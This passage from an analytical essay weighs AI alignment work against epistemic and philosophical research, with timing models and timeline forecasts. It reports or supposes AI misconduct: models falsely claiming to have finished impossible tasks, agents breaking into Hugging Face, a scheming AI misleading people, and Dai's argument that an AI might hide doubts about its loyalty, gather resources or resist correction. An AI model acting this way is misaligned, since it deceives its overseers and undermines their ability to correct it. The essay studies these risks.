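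Human researchers make mistakes about this too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on people's approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an AI might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Models already misreport their work on hard tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

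Papers with no individual errors could still add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose we initially think a new model is equally likely to be scheming or not, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, each doubles the odds against scheming, which brings them to 1,024 to 1 and leaves about a 0.1% chance that the model is scheming. If the papers all depend on the same doubtful assumption, the ten together may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. The odds against scheming would then be only about 2 to 1, which leaves about a 1 in 3 chance. Papers written by copies of one model are particularly likely to share assumptions, because the copies have the same training.

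In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here people might discover the error only after releasing the model. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think AI has to learn to do this kind of work reliably the first time, even though human approval is a poor guide to whether it has succeeded. Researchers could train it on similar tasks with known answers and learn to predict when the skill will transfer. They could also use scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they could not judge unaided, for example by dividing it into smaller questions. Neither approach is ready, and existing methods of scalable oversight in particular do not adequately handle pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions.

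AI philosophy also lacks an answer key, so research on how to train and check reasoning without one could reduce both misalignment and epistemic failures. Finnveden includes scalable oversight among the epistemic projects he most wants people to work on. Making models better at reasoning in general would help less, because a more capable model could also produce more convincing errors.

### Advice that people trust too much

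Tools meant to help people find the truth could also mislead them. According to Forethought, the danger of epistemic misalignment depends on how easily people can check a tool's answers. A forecasting tool builds a track record that anyone can inspect, but a tool for conceptual research does not. If developers reward the research tool for answers that people find helpful, it may learn to persuade people rather than help them find the truth.

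Early tools may do fairly well because the models they use generally have sensible judgement. The danger grows when developers use AI to improve the tools far beyond that level, because subtle errors in the AI systems that judge the work may get worse with each round. A misaligned AI could also mislead people who can't check its answers, in order to take away their power.

An invented example shows how much harm persuasion can do when it does not depend on the truth. Suppose two advisers each answer 100 hard questions and get 70 right. Adviser A persuades people of 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Adviser B also persuades them of 90% of its right answers, but only 30% of its wrong ones, because it shows its evidence and people can spot the weak points.

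| | True answers people accept | False answers people accept |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 63 | 27 |
| Adviser B | 63 | 9 |

The two advisers know the same amount, but people who listen to A end up with three times as many false beliefs. If one of those beliefs is that a misaligned model is safe to release, the mistake adds to the risk from misalignment.

Finnveden wrote in 2024 that, based on one test, models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. To check whether this is still true, he suggests asking a team to make an AI as subtly misleading as possible about events in the coming months. If people who receive its advice make terrible forecasts without noticing, we should assume a scheming AI could mislead them too.

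Trust lock-in, in which people keep trusting a tool that does not deserve it, could make such damage last. Forethought thinks automation may worsen this problem. Building a good tool for tracking misinformation today takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations are more likely to have. If AI does most of the development, the main requirement will be computing power, which anyone with enough money can buy.

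Forethought points out that declining to build such tools would not stop some other tool from gaining the advantage of being first. It recommends getting good tools into use early and making them open to inspection, so that people can settle disputes about which to trust. It does not yet have a clear picture of how to solve epistemic misalignment itself.

### Could better reasoning speed up AI?

Current models learn much less from each example than people do, and make up for it by training on enormous amounts of data. This works well for games, mathematics and coding, but there is far less good data on philosophy or long-term strategy. Dai has asked whether AI could become good at those subjects without learning as efficiently as humans. An AI that learned that efficiently would probably be more capable at everything else too, and might arrive before anyone knew how to align it.

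An advocate of better AI advisers replied that developers could collect more examples of good judgement, but had no ready example of how to do this. The other suggestion was to get better reasoning out of existing models through structured debates and similar systems. This seems safer because the models do not have to become more capable, but it may not be enough for philosophy if they all share the same mistake.

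### Certainty about values and competence at philosophy

Dai has also argued that good philosophical reasoning may conflict directly with alignment. He expects an AI's philosophical beliefs to influence what it does, and reasons from there:

1. To do good alignment research, an AI needs to understand what values are.
2. Metaethics is unsolved, so a competent AI should be uncertain about this.
3. On several plausible views, an AI should not simply serve human wishes. If there are objective moral truths, it may have to follow them when people are mistaken. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach after long reflection, the AI's own values may differ from ours.
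4. A competent AI therefore cannot be certain that it ought to do what people want.
5. Training it to be certain anyway may suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning.

Such training might lead an AI to adopt a strong form of the view that there are no moral truths, because that view makes loyalty to humans easiest to justify. The AI might profess uncertainty but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. In the worst case, it would conclude that its loyalty was unjustified and learn to hide that conclusion.

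Dai thinks someone who is very unsure about ethics should gather useful resources, avoid moral catastrophes and wait until they know more. The same reasoning might lead an AI to collect resources for itself, which is one of the behaviours alignment researchers most want to prevent. An AI that was better at strategy and philosophy than its developers might also find it hard to justify accepting their corrections.

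One reply is to divide the work among a system that does philosophy without making decisions, another that uses its findings to advise people, and simple tools that carry out instructions. The person who suggested this was unsure whether the conflict would remain. At least the advising system would still have to decide how much weight to give an argument that its users' wishes were wrong.

The argument is also weaker against Christiano's definition of alignment. An AI can be intent-aligned while doubting that it is always right to do what people want, just as a civil servant can carry out a lawful policy without a settled view of metaethics. Dai's concern is more serious for training that demands complete certainty, or for an AI that will act without supervision for a long time. He was unsure how much the argument should change his views. Researchers could begin to test the argument by measuring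 how well a model judges philosophical arguments before and after alignment training.

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) would put less emphasis on fixed values and more on giving AI better metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. This includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, looking for other points of view and noticing when a usual method has stopped working. They think AI may need this kind of wisdom in addition to alignment with human values, or perhaps instead of it, because people disagree about values and today's values may be wrong. For example, an AI might check that it has understood each of several conflicting moral standards, then avoid an action that could be harmful by any one of them.

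Such habits could prevent many accidents, including the power-grid agent's. They might not stop an AI that already knows an action is wrong, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Johnson and colleagues also warn that training usually rewards a model's answers rather than its reasoning, so a model may learn to imitate wise decisions without reasoning wisely.

### How large would the side effects have to be?

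In the first example of the formula, with both risks at 20% and s at 0.5, halving the risk of misalignment raises the value of the future from 0.72 to 0.81. The next table shows what happens if epistemic work halves the risk of epistemic failure, to 10%, and also changes the risk of misalignment.

| Risk of misalignment after the work | Value of the future | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24.2% | 0.72 | No better than doing nothing |
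| 20% | 0.76 | Better than nothing, but worse than halving misalignment |
| 14.7% | 0.81 | As good as halving misalignment |
| 10% | 0.855 | Better than halving misalignment |

Epistemic work that halves the risk of epistemic failure is therefore as valuable as halving the risk of misalignment only if it also cuts misalignment risk from 20% to about 14.7%, a little over half the reduction that the alignment work achieves directly. The proportion is about the same for small projects. A project that removes 1% of the epistemic risk is as valuable as one that removes 1% of the misalignment risk if it also removes about 0.56% of the misalignment risk.

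Finnveden's estimate suggests that side effects this large are possible. If well-calibrated beliefs would halve the 20% risk, epistemic work would have to move people roughly halfway from their current beliefs to well-calibrated ones to have an effect that large. That would be a lot for any advisory tool to achieve, especially if the people who most need the advice have reasons not to follow it. But the work would lose all its value if it raised the risk of misalignment by just over four percentage points, for example by making AI more capable before anyone could align it.

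Some projects on AI reasoning will reduce the risk of misalignment much more than others. Better methods for checking AI-written alignment research could reduce it substantially, because a wrong safety assessment can lead directly to the release of a misaligned model. A project on how an aligned civilisation should treat digital minds would probably do much less to prevent an AI takeover, so its value would have to come almost entirely from avoiding moral mistakes.

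## Which problems must be solved before powerful AI arrives?

Research helps only if it is finished before the decision it was meant to inform. Suppose a team needs eight years to find a reliable way of checking AI-written alignment research, but companies will start relying on such research in three. However good the method is, it will arrive five years after the companies needed it. A project's value therefore depends on how its time-to-solution, the time the problem would take to solve, compares with the time left before anyone needs the answer.

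Developers have to solve misalignment before they build an AI that could take over, but questions in ethics and decision theory can stay open until somebody is about to make an irreversible decision that depends on them. Such a decision might come within months of the first very powerful AI, or not for centuries if people are careful. Answering these questions could therefore take longer than solving misalignment and still be less urgent.

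### Reasons to start early and reasons to wait

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gave one main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that another danger was more important, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

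He also gave four reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- **Changing course.** The sooner people notice that they are heading in the wrong direction, the less effort they waste.
- **Self-improvement.** Skills and good organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them early.
- **Growth.** An hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has stages that must follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper do.

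Ord recommended putting more effort into strategy and growth over the following decade, and more into specific risks in the decades after that. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or attract other people to the field. At the time, the median expert in a survey he cited gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

Ord's decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule it is now time for research on specific risks. Nearsightedness is also a much smaller problem for misalignment research than it was, because researchers can study real models that cheat and break into companies. It was probably never as serious a problem for the foundations of decision theory as for misalignment, since the right answer to Newcomb's problem does not depend on how anyone builds an AI. But nobody knows which philosophical questions an AI will have to answer first,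 so philosophers who choose a question today may still choose the wrong one.

### Preparing for AI that comes soon

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave another reason to do specific research early. If AI comes soon, only the people already working on safety can help, so each of them makes a bigger difference than if AI comes late, when many others will have had time to work on the problem.

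He compared a little extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with a little extra work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. When people have very little idea how hard a problem is, he argued, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. One more unit is then worth less the more work others will do before the deadline. The value of "soon" work relative to "later" work is the product of three ratios, which he asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate:

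| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI comes soon ÷ probability that it comes later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Usefulness of today's work if AI comes soon ÷ its usefulness if AI comes later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work the problem receives if AI comes later ÷ total if AI comes soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

Multiplying the medians gives 3.3, so work that assumed AI would come soon was about three times as valuable as work that assumed it would come later, even though the median researcher thought AI coming soon was only about a fifth as likely.

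Cotton-Barratt then considered that work done now might attract more work in future. If effort on a problem grows exponentially, adding 1% today also adds 1% at every later date. The calculation then depends on the amount of work done so far rather than the amount still to come. The median researcher thought the "later" problem had already received three times as much work as the "soon" one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes "later" work about one and a half times as valuable.

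He expected the truth to lie between the two models. He also warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. In the first model, combining all the lowest estimates gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining all the highest gives 153.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

Ord was less certain about serial depth than about his other reasons. Examples from business suggested that it required starting at most a couple of years ahead. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks serial depth is far more important. He is concerned about serial time, research time that adding people cannot shorten because each step depends on the one before.

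Soares illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that brings AI forward by two years then makes success impossible, even if it completes all the divisible work.

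Soares thinks many people can study models' behaviour in parallel, but that developing a theory of minds and optimisation depends much more on steps that must be done in order. He thinks a technical field often builds on subtly bad concepts until a new generation learns them well enough to see their flaws and replace them. Five years will not be enough if alignment needs three rounds of this.

Much of philosophy also seems serial, which would be a reason to start on it early. But the 25-year pieces are invented, and the history of mathematics and physics is only loose evidence about how long alignment or metaphilosophy would take. A field may also progress slowly because few people work on it, or because its questions have no answer.

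### Several problems with the same deadline

Dai's *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* lists many separate dangers from AI. He suggests that because there are so many, a short pause in AI development may be worth surprisingly little compared with a long one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a good future requires solving five problems, and that the chance of solving each within t years is 1 − exp(−t/10). If progress on each is independent, the chance of solving all five within t years is (1 − exp(−t/10))⁵.

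| Years available | One problem solved | All five solved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 1% |
| 10 | 63% | 10% |
| 15 | 78% | 28% |
| 20 | 86% | 48% |

If only one problem must be solved, the first five years of research add the most to the chance of success, and each later period adds less. With five problems, the first five years add almost nothing, because at least one problem nearly always remains unsolved. If AI would otherwise arrive in year 5, a five-year pause raises the chance of solving all five by 9 percentage points, while a ten-year pause raises it by 27, three times as much.

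With n problems, each extra year is worth more than the last until year 10 × ln(n), which is about year 16 for five problems. After that, returns diminish.

The result also depends on the problems being independent. If one breakthrough in metaphilosophy would solve all five, the chance of solving them all is the same as the chance of solving one, and the early years are again the most valuable. If the problems are equally likely to be linked in this way or independent, the chance of solving all five is 20% after 5 years, 37% after 10 and 53% after 15, so a ten-year pause is worth about twice as much as a five-year one.

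It also matters whether one failure ruins everything. If each unsolved problem destroys only a fifth of the future's value, the expected share that people save is 39% after 5 years, 63% after 10 and 78% after 15, the same as if there were only one problem.

Dai's own example is less dramatic than the one in the table. It has four problems, each starting with a 50% chance of being solved, and every ten years of pause halves the chance of failure on each. The first decade raises the chance of solving all four by 25 points, the second by 27 and the third by 19. He claimed only that having several problems makes the returns to pausing increase, or at least diminish more slowly. He also favoured long pauses because technology might raise human intelligence in the meantime, and because people might eventually understand enough to make a much better decision about whether to continue.

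The philosopher William MacAskill disagrees. He thinks the value of slowing an intelligence explosion grows no faster than the logarithm of the explosion's length. Stretching it from six months to a year would then be worth at least as much as stretching it from one decade to two, and far easier to achieve. Short delays also keep people from being taken completely by surprise. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, the post in which Soares set out his argument, similarly guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how to build advanced AI and reaching strong superintelligence could be worth 0.5 to 1% of the future.

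Dai and MacAskill could both be right, but about different problems. Extra time to prepare for misuse or sudden job losses probably has diminishing returns, since partial preparations help. Dai's argument is more plausible for mistakes any one of which would waste most of the future.

### Leaving philosophy to later AI systems

Humans may not have to solve ethics and decision theory themselves, even if that work would take decades. On this view, people should build an aligned AI that lets them correct it, then ask it to work on those problems. They have to solve misalignment first because nobody could trust a misaligned AI to fix its own aims.

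This approach, called deferral, could also overcome the shortage of serial time. An AI that thought as well as a person but 50 times as fast could do 25 years of serial thinking in six months. Dai, who is usually wary of deferral, has noted that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because science has to wait for experimental results.

Cotton-Barratt's model supports the same conclusion. If millions of AI philosophers will eventually study anthropic reasoning, one more human studying it today adds almost nothing to the total. Some supporters of deferral add that many of the questions, such as how to bargain with distant civilisations, arise only once AI is extremely powerful.

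DiGiovanni agrees that some of these decisions are not urgent in themselves. But the first AI systems trusted with them would pass on their starting attitudes towards wisdom concepts to their successors. If those attitudes were unsound, handing the decisions over to AI could be "garbage in, garbage out".

Copying many human minds and asking them instead might not help. DiGiovanni points out that chance could determine which humans were chosen, and that competition around advanced AI might spread philosophical views for reasons other than their merit.

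His reply implies that people's early task is only to give the first trusted AI systems sound starting attitudes, which is a smaller task than answering every philosophical question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aligned AI has a 90% chance of getting the important questions right if it starts well and a 40% chance if it starts badly, and that developers have a 50% chance of starting it well by default. Deferring to it then succeeds 65% of the time. Research that raised the chance of a good start to 70% would raise the chance of success to 75%.

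Supporters of deferral can answer that the realistic alternative is for politicians and executives to decide without careful reflection. If AI systems become at least as good as the best human philosophers on today's questions, they may handle unfamiliar ones no worse than those philosophers would, and better than the politicians and executives. Dai worries that different AI systems could give different people different answers. Leaders might then follow whichever adviser they already had.

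### Can research finish in time?

In a 2026 essay, Michael Dickens doubts that ordinary research can deal with "post-alignment problems", his term for the dangers that would remain even if AI were aligned. They include misuse, the treatment of AI systems and animals, permanent mass unemployment, a gradual loss of human power, and moral error. Research agendas on these subjects usually assume that the answer is to fund more research.

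If AI transforms the world within ten years, Dickens argues, that will not work. Researchers on these problems cannot tell how much progress they have made or how much remains, and he can think of comparable philosophical problems that have seen depressingly little progress in 300 years. Most projects also address only one problem, while a failure on any of them could be catastrophic. He would rather make it more likely that somebody solves all of them eventually, and considers four ways to do so:

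| Approach | One of Dickens's doubts |
|---|---|
| Study which strategy is best | People soon have to stop comparing strategies and choose one |
| Pause frontier AI development | A global pause is hard to achieve, and people may not use the time for these problems |
| Build human-level AI, then pause while it helps | AI will be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so an intelligence explosion may come first |
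| Find out how to make a superintelligence solve the problems | Nobody knows how to judge its philosophy well enough to train it |

Dickens favours a pause, though with serious doubts. He says AI companies at least work on alignment but largely ignore these other problems, so more time could make a bigger difference to these problems than to alignment. But most people do not care much about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, and an aligned superintelligence might treat both better than humans would.

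One commenter objected that human-level AI could solve any problem that humans could. The commenter accepted that AI might be worse at philosophy than at tasks that are easier to check, but expected a superintelligence to be better at philosophy than people are now. Dickens's third approach would also help with misalignment, since human-level systems are easier to control and would provide better evidence about how to control their successors.

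Another reader thought Dickens had mixed two kinds of problem. Moral error and the welfare of AI systems involve deep philosophical questions, but misuse and animal welfare seemed to this reader to be mainly matters of governance, where governments and companies can make progress without settling any philosophical questions.

MacAskill's objection to Dai also applies to Dickens. MacAskill sees no reason to make a complete solution the goal when partial progress has value too. Developers could train AI to work on these problems months earlier than they otherwise would. They could also check models for hidden backdoors, and agree that AI systems must obey the law so that nobody can use them to stage a coup.

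These objections greatly weaken Dickens's argument as applied to problems where partial progress counts, but weaken it less as applied to philosophical errors. As Dai replied to MacAskill, people have only their own judgement for assessing progress on philosophical questions, and it may be easier for AI systems to satisfy that judgement than to make real progress.

### How much time is left?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who work with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, give one of the shortest recent timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). In November 2026 they all predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

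They changed their forecast because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an easier milestone than powerful AI, at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In a later AI Futures Project update, Brendan Halstead put the chance of reaching it by January 2030 at only 60%, even if development went as fast as was technically feasible.

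Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Outsiders also cannot check all the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress is accelerating, but notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

OpenAI's progress in automating research looks fast but incomplete. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. People remained central to the company's research.

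*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, gives a much longer timeline. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

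The two forecasts could both be right, because an AI could replace AI researchers before lawyers and accountants. But a gap of more than 20 years would be surprising if automated researchers could quickly improve AI's other skills.

The experts may also be too cautious. In an earlier wave of the same survey, the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. This is limited evidence, because the model solved 5 of 15 problems, and programming tests may be a poor guide to performance in whole occupations.

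### How the forecasts change the ranking

In the next table, the short forecast leaves one year and the long one leaves 24. This is a simplification because neither milestone is a deadline, but little time may remain once AI is improving itself quickly. The projects and their typical durations are invented. The gains are calculated using the earlier formula for the value of the future, assuming that both risks are 20% and that an epistemic catastrophe would destroy half of the future's value. The chance of finishing within t years is 1 − exp(−t/T), where T is the typical duration.

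| Project | Typical duration | Gain if finished | Expected gain with 1 year | Expected gain with 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the risk of misalignment | 3 years | 0.09 | 0.0255 | 0.0900 |
| Give the first trusted AI systems sound starting attitudes, cutting epistemic risk by a quarter | 3 years | 0.02 | 0.0057 | 0.0200 |
| Answer foundational questions, halving epistemic risk | 30 years | 0.04 | 0.0013 | 0.0220 |

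The misalignment project is the most valuable under both forecasts. It is worth about 19 times as much as the foundational project if powerful AI is one year away, and about 4 times as much if it is 24 years away. Of the two epistemic projects, the one on starting attitudes is worth more than four times as much as the foundational one with one year left, but slightly less with 24 years left.

Deferring the foundational questions to later AI systems could reverse that last result. If those systems have an 80% chance of answering the questions correctly anyway, human work on the questions is worth only a fifth as much, or 0.0044 with 24 years left. Starting attitudes would then be the better epistemic project under both forecasts.

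The table gives the value of whole projects, so it does not show where one more person would be most useful. Far fewer people do foundational work, which could make up for a fourfold disadvantage and perhaps even a nineteenfold one. But someone new to decision theory is unlikely to contribute much within a year, so neglectedness is a weaker argument for foundational work if the short forecast is right.

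People who are unsure which forecast to believe can use Cotton-Barratt's reasoning. Suppose someone gives the short forecast a 20% chance and the long one 80%, and expects a problem to receive ten times as much work if AI comes late. If today's work would be equally useful in both cases, preparing for the short forecast is worth 0.2 ÷ 0.8 × 10 = 2.5 times as much as preparing for the long one.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* challenges this kind of calculation. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, and the future probably goes better by default when AI comes later, partly because institutions have longer to respond. Suppose the risk of takeover is the same in both cases, but other failures would destroy half of the remaining value if AI comes soon and only a tenth if it comes late. The advantage of preparing for early AI then falls from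 a factor of 2.5 to about 1.4.

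## Can solving a well-understood problem first make things worse?

Solving one safety problem could leave less time to solve the others, because companies decide when to release an AI system partly by considering which safety problems remain, and having one fewer could bring the release forward. Wei Dai made this argument in November 2025 in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* and concluded that some successful safety work may do more harm than good.

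### How a solution could bring AI forward

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily see and understand it. An illegible problem is obscure to them, perhaps because it is hard to follow or falls in a blind spot that many people share. Real problems lie on a spectrum, but Dai sorts them into two groups to keep the argument simple:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or to let others deploy it, while they can see that a legible problem remains unsolved.
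2. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so powerful AI arrives sooner.
3. Leaders do not wait for solutions to illegible problems, because they do not recognise them.
4. Earlier deployment therefore leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, some of which could lead to an existential catastrophe.

On this reasoning, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, for the same reason as work on making AI more capable. A convincing but faulty solution would have the same effect as a good one, because leaders stop waiting when a problem appears solved on the information they have.

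Many readers asked Dai for examples. He replied that for most AI companies the most legible problems include models that say they want to exterminate humanity, or that help terrorists make biological weapons. He was reluctant to name illegible problems because he expected readers to dismiss any they could not see were real. He later published a list in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. Besides the foundational questions in ethics and decision theory, it includes the danger that AI will give people so much power that it corrupts their values, and the danger that AI will manipulate people without intending to.

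Misalignment can be legible or illegible. Everyone can understand why an AI should not break into a company, but few people would notice if an AI's idea of acceptable influence differed slightly from ours. Most philosophical errors are illegible. If Dai is right, the case for working on them is stronger than a comparison of p and q suggests, because progress on the best-known forms of misalignment would leave less time to solve the philosophical problems.

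### What three lost years would cost

Suppose an illegible problem has a 50% chance of being solved by year 7 and a 63% chance by year 10, following the solution curve used earlier for research that typically takes ten years. Researchers will solve a legible problem in year 10 at their present pace, or in year 7 if more people join them.

If leaders wait to deploy until the legible problem is solved, the extra work moves deployment from year 10 to year 7, and the chance of solving the illegible problem in time falls by 13 percentage points. If they deploy in year 7 regardless, the extra work doesn't lower that chance, and it gets the legible problem solved in time. The next table shows the chance of a good future if that requires solving both problems.

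| | Leaders wait for the legible problem | Leaders deploy in year 7 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra work | 63% | 0% |
| With extra work | 50% | 50% |
| Effect of the extra work | −13 points | +50 points |

With these invented numbers, the extra work does harm only if the chance that leaders would wait is above about 79%. So someone who finds Dai's first premise fairly plausible could still support work on a legible problem that threatened everything.

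The result changes if the legible problem is less serious. If leaving it unsolved would destroy only a fifth of the future's value, the extra work gains 10 points when leaders would have deployed anyway, and does harm once the chance that they would have waited exceeds about 43%. Dai's argument is therefore most persuasive for problems that companies care about a lot but that could not cause a catastrophe on their own, such as a chatbot that embarrasses its maker.

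### Why explaining a problem may be better than solving it

Dai ranks making illegible problems legible above solving problems of either kind. Solving legible problems brings deployment forward. Solving an illegible problem directly may achieve little, because the work is hard and companies are unlikely to adopt a solution if they do not see its purpose. But if leaders come to understand the problem, they will delay deployment until somebody solves it, which Dai considers almost as good as a solution.

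Suppose a team has a 30% chance of solving an illegible problem, and companies have a 10% chance of using a solution to a problem they do not recognise. The team then succeeds 3% of the time. If it instead has a 20% chance of making leaders understand the problem, and they always wait for a solution, it succeeds 20% of the time. But if leaders who understand a problem wait only one time in ten, the figure falls to 2%, and the team should have worked on the solution. (These numbers are also invented.)

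Dai's ranking therefore depends on his first premise. If leaders do not wait, working on legible problems does little harm, and explaining the illegible ones does less good.

The argument also implies that a project can become harmful by succeeding. A researcher working on an illegible problem may make it legible, and by Dai's reasoning should then move to another that is still illegible. One commenter thought this relied too much on a sharp division between legible and illegible problems. If leaders come to understand a problem gradually, further work on solving it may be a good way to help them understand it.

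Dai came to doubt that anyone could make every problem on his list legible. He suggested persuading leaders that there are probably important problems they and their advisers cannot see, and that it is therefore risky to base deployment decisions only on the problems they can see. This could delay deployment without anyone having to explain each problem. But a leader who accepted the argument would have no obvious way to tell when it was safe to deploy.

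### Would leaders really wait?

The most common objection in the comments on Dai's post was that leaders deploy AI despite problems everybody can see. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another commenter expected that competition would make companies deploy an AI even if someone showed them it had a 20% chance of a catastrophic safety failure.

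Dai replied that his argument could be restated in terms of whichever problems are likely to delay deployment. This preserves the logic but makes the argument harder to use. A researcher choosing a project would have to know which problems companies will delay deployment to solve, and could not work that out from legibility alone.

Dai said the idea came to him while trying to work out why he felt bad about Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had long wanted more philosophers in the field. A commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor model spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Without Carlsmith, the commenter argued, the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

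Another commenter suggested that Carlsmith could make illegible problems legible to Anthropic's staff, and Dai agreed. According to a comment under *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems, except when people are helping colleagues understand the illegible ones.

A subtler objection is that legibility depends on the audience. One commenter understood from a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that he looks for problems that AI companies do not yet recognise but will want to solve by the time they are about to deploy transformative AI. Many people who work on misalignment may think they are already doing what Dai recommends, because executives understand misalignment much less well than researchers do. Dai expects executives to notice misalignment eventually but to keep missing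 the philosophical problems.

For the same reason, he criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, for focusing its public arguments on takeover by a misaligned AI. After a breakthrough in alignment, the public would think there was no longer a reason to wait, even though the other problems remained.

### Stepping stones and false leads

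Paul Christiano has a different reason for working on legible problems, which Dai restates as the idea that a less legible problem may depend on a more legible one. For example, researchers may need to learn how to align current models before they can find methods that keep working as AI becomes more capable. Work on reinforcement learning from human feedback would then be useful for the knowledge and skills it builds, even if it also brought products to market sooner.

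Dai said he would question how much the harder problem depends on the easier one, and how promising current approaches to the harder one are. He would also ask Christiano whether less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. This is a fair question for someone choosing a career, but it does not answer Christiano's point about misalignment, because somebody has to work on aligning current systems if that is the only way to align very capable ones.

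A related objection is that Dai's comparison assumed legible and illegible problems were equally tractable. A problem often becomes legible because researchers can demonstrate it, which lets them build a small model with the fault, try a remedy and see whether it works. A commenter therefore argued that safety research is most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous, when the problems will probably be legible, but admitted that they would also be less neglected by then.

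Research on a legible problem can also show that the problem is harder than people thought. One reader gave the example of defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. If those defences keep failing, that is a reason for caution. Dai's second premise applies to work that makes a problem look solved, but much good safety research shows that a problem is still unsolved.

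Dai's advice could also move scarce researchers from urgent problems to fruitless ones, if legibility is a fairly good guide to importance and leaders do not wait anyway. A commenter supported publishing lists of neglected problems but suspected that many were neglected for good reason, and asked for examples of problems that had once seemed obscure and were now obviously important.

Dai pointed to a philosopher who thought Dai's problems were important but saw little interest among AI researchers in work on them. Dai has also said that some problems on his list have become more legible over the years, but neither reply shows that the rest are important.

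But researchers may avoid a problem for reasons unrelated to its importance. In *Why do you think this work has less value*, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative told Dai that his job required legible research that a fair number of other people found useful. He also worked far better when he had a clear way to approach a problem and got a lot of response. These are sensible career considerations, but they would steer people away from obscure problems, including important ones.

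Finally, one commenter distrusted the form of Dai's argument, since people could justify almost any inaction by claiming that others would respond badly to something plainly good. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable AI does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Anyone who accepts that case therefore can't reject Dai's argument for its form alone.

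### OpenAI's pauses

When Dai wrote, there was little evidence about whether a leading company would hold back. OpenAI provided some in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, partly to gather more evidence of alignment. It said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

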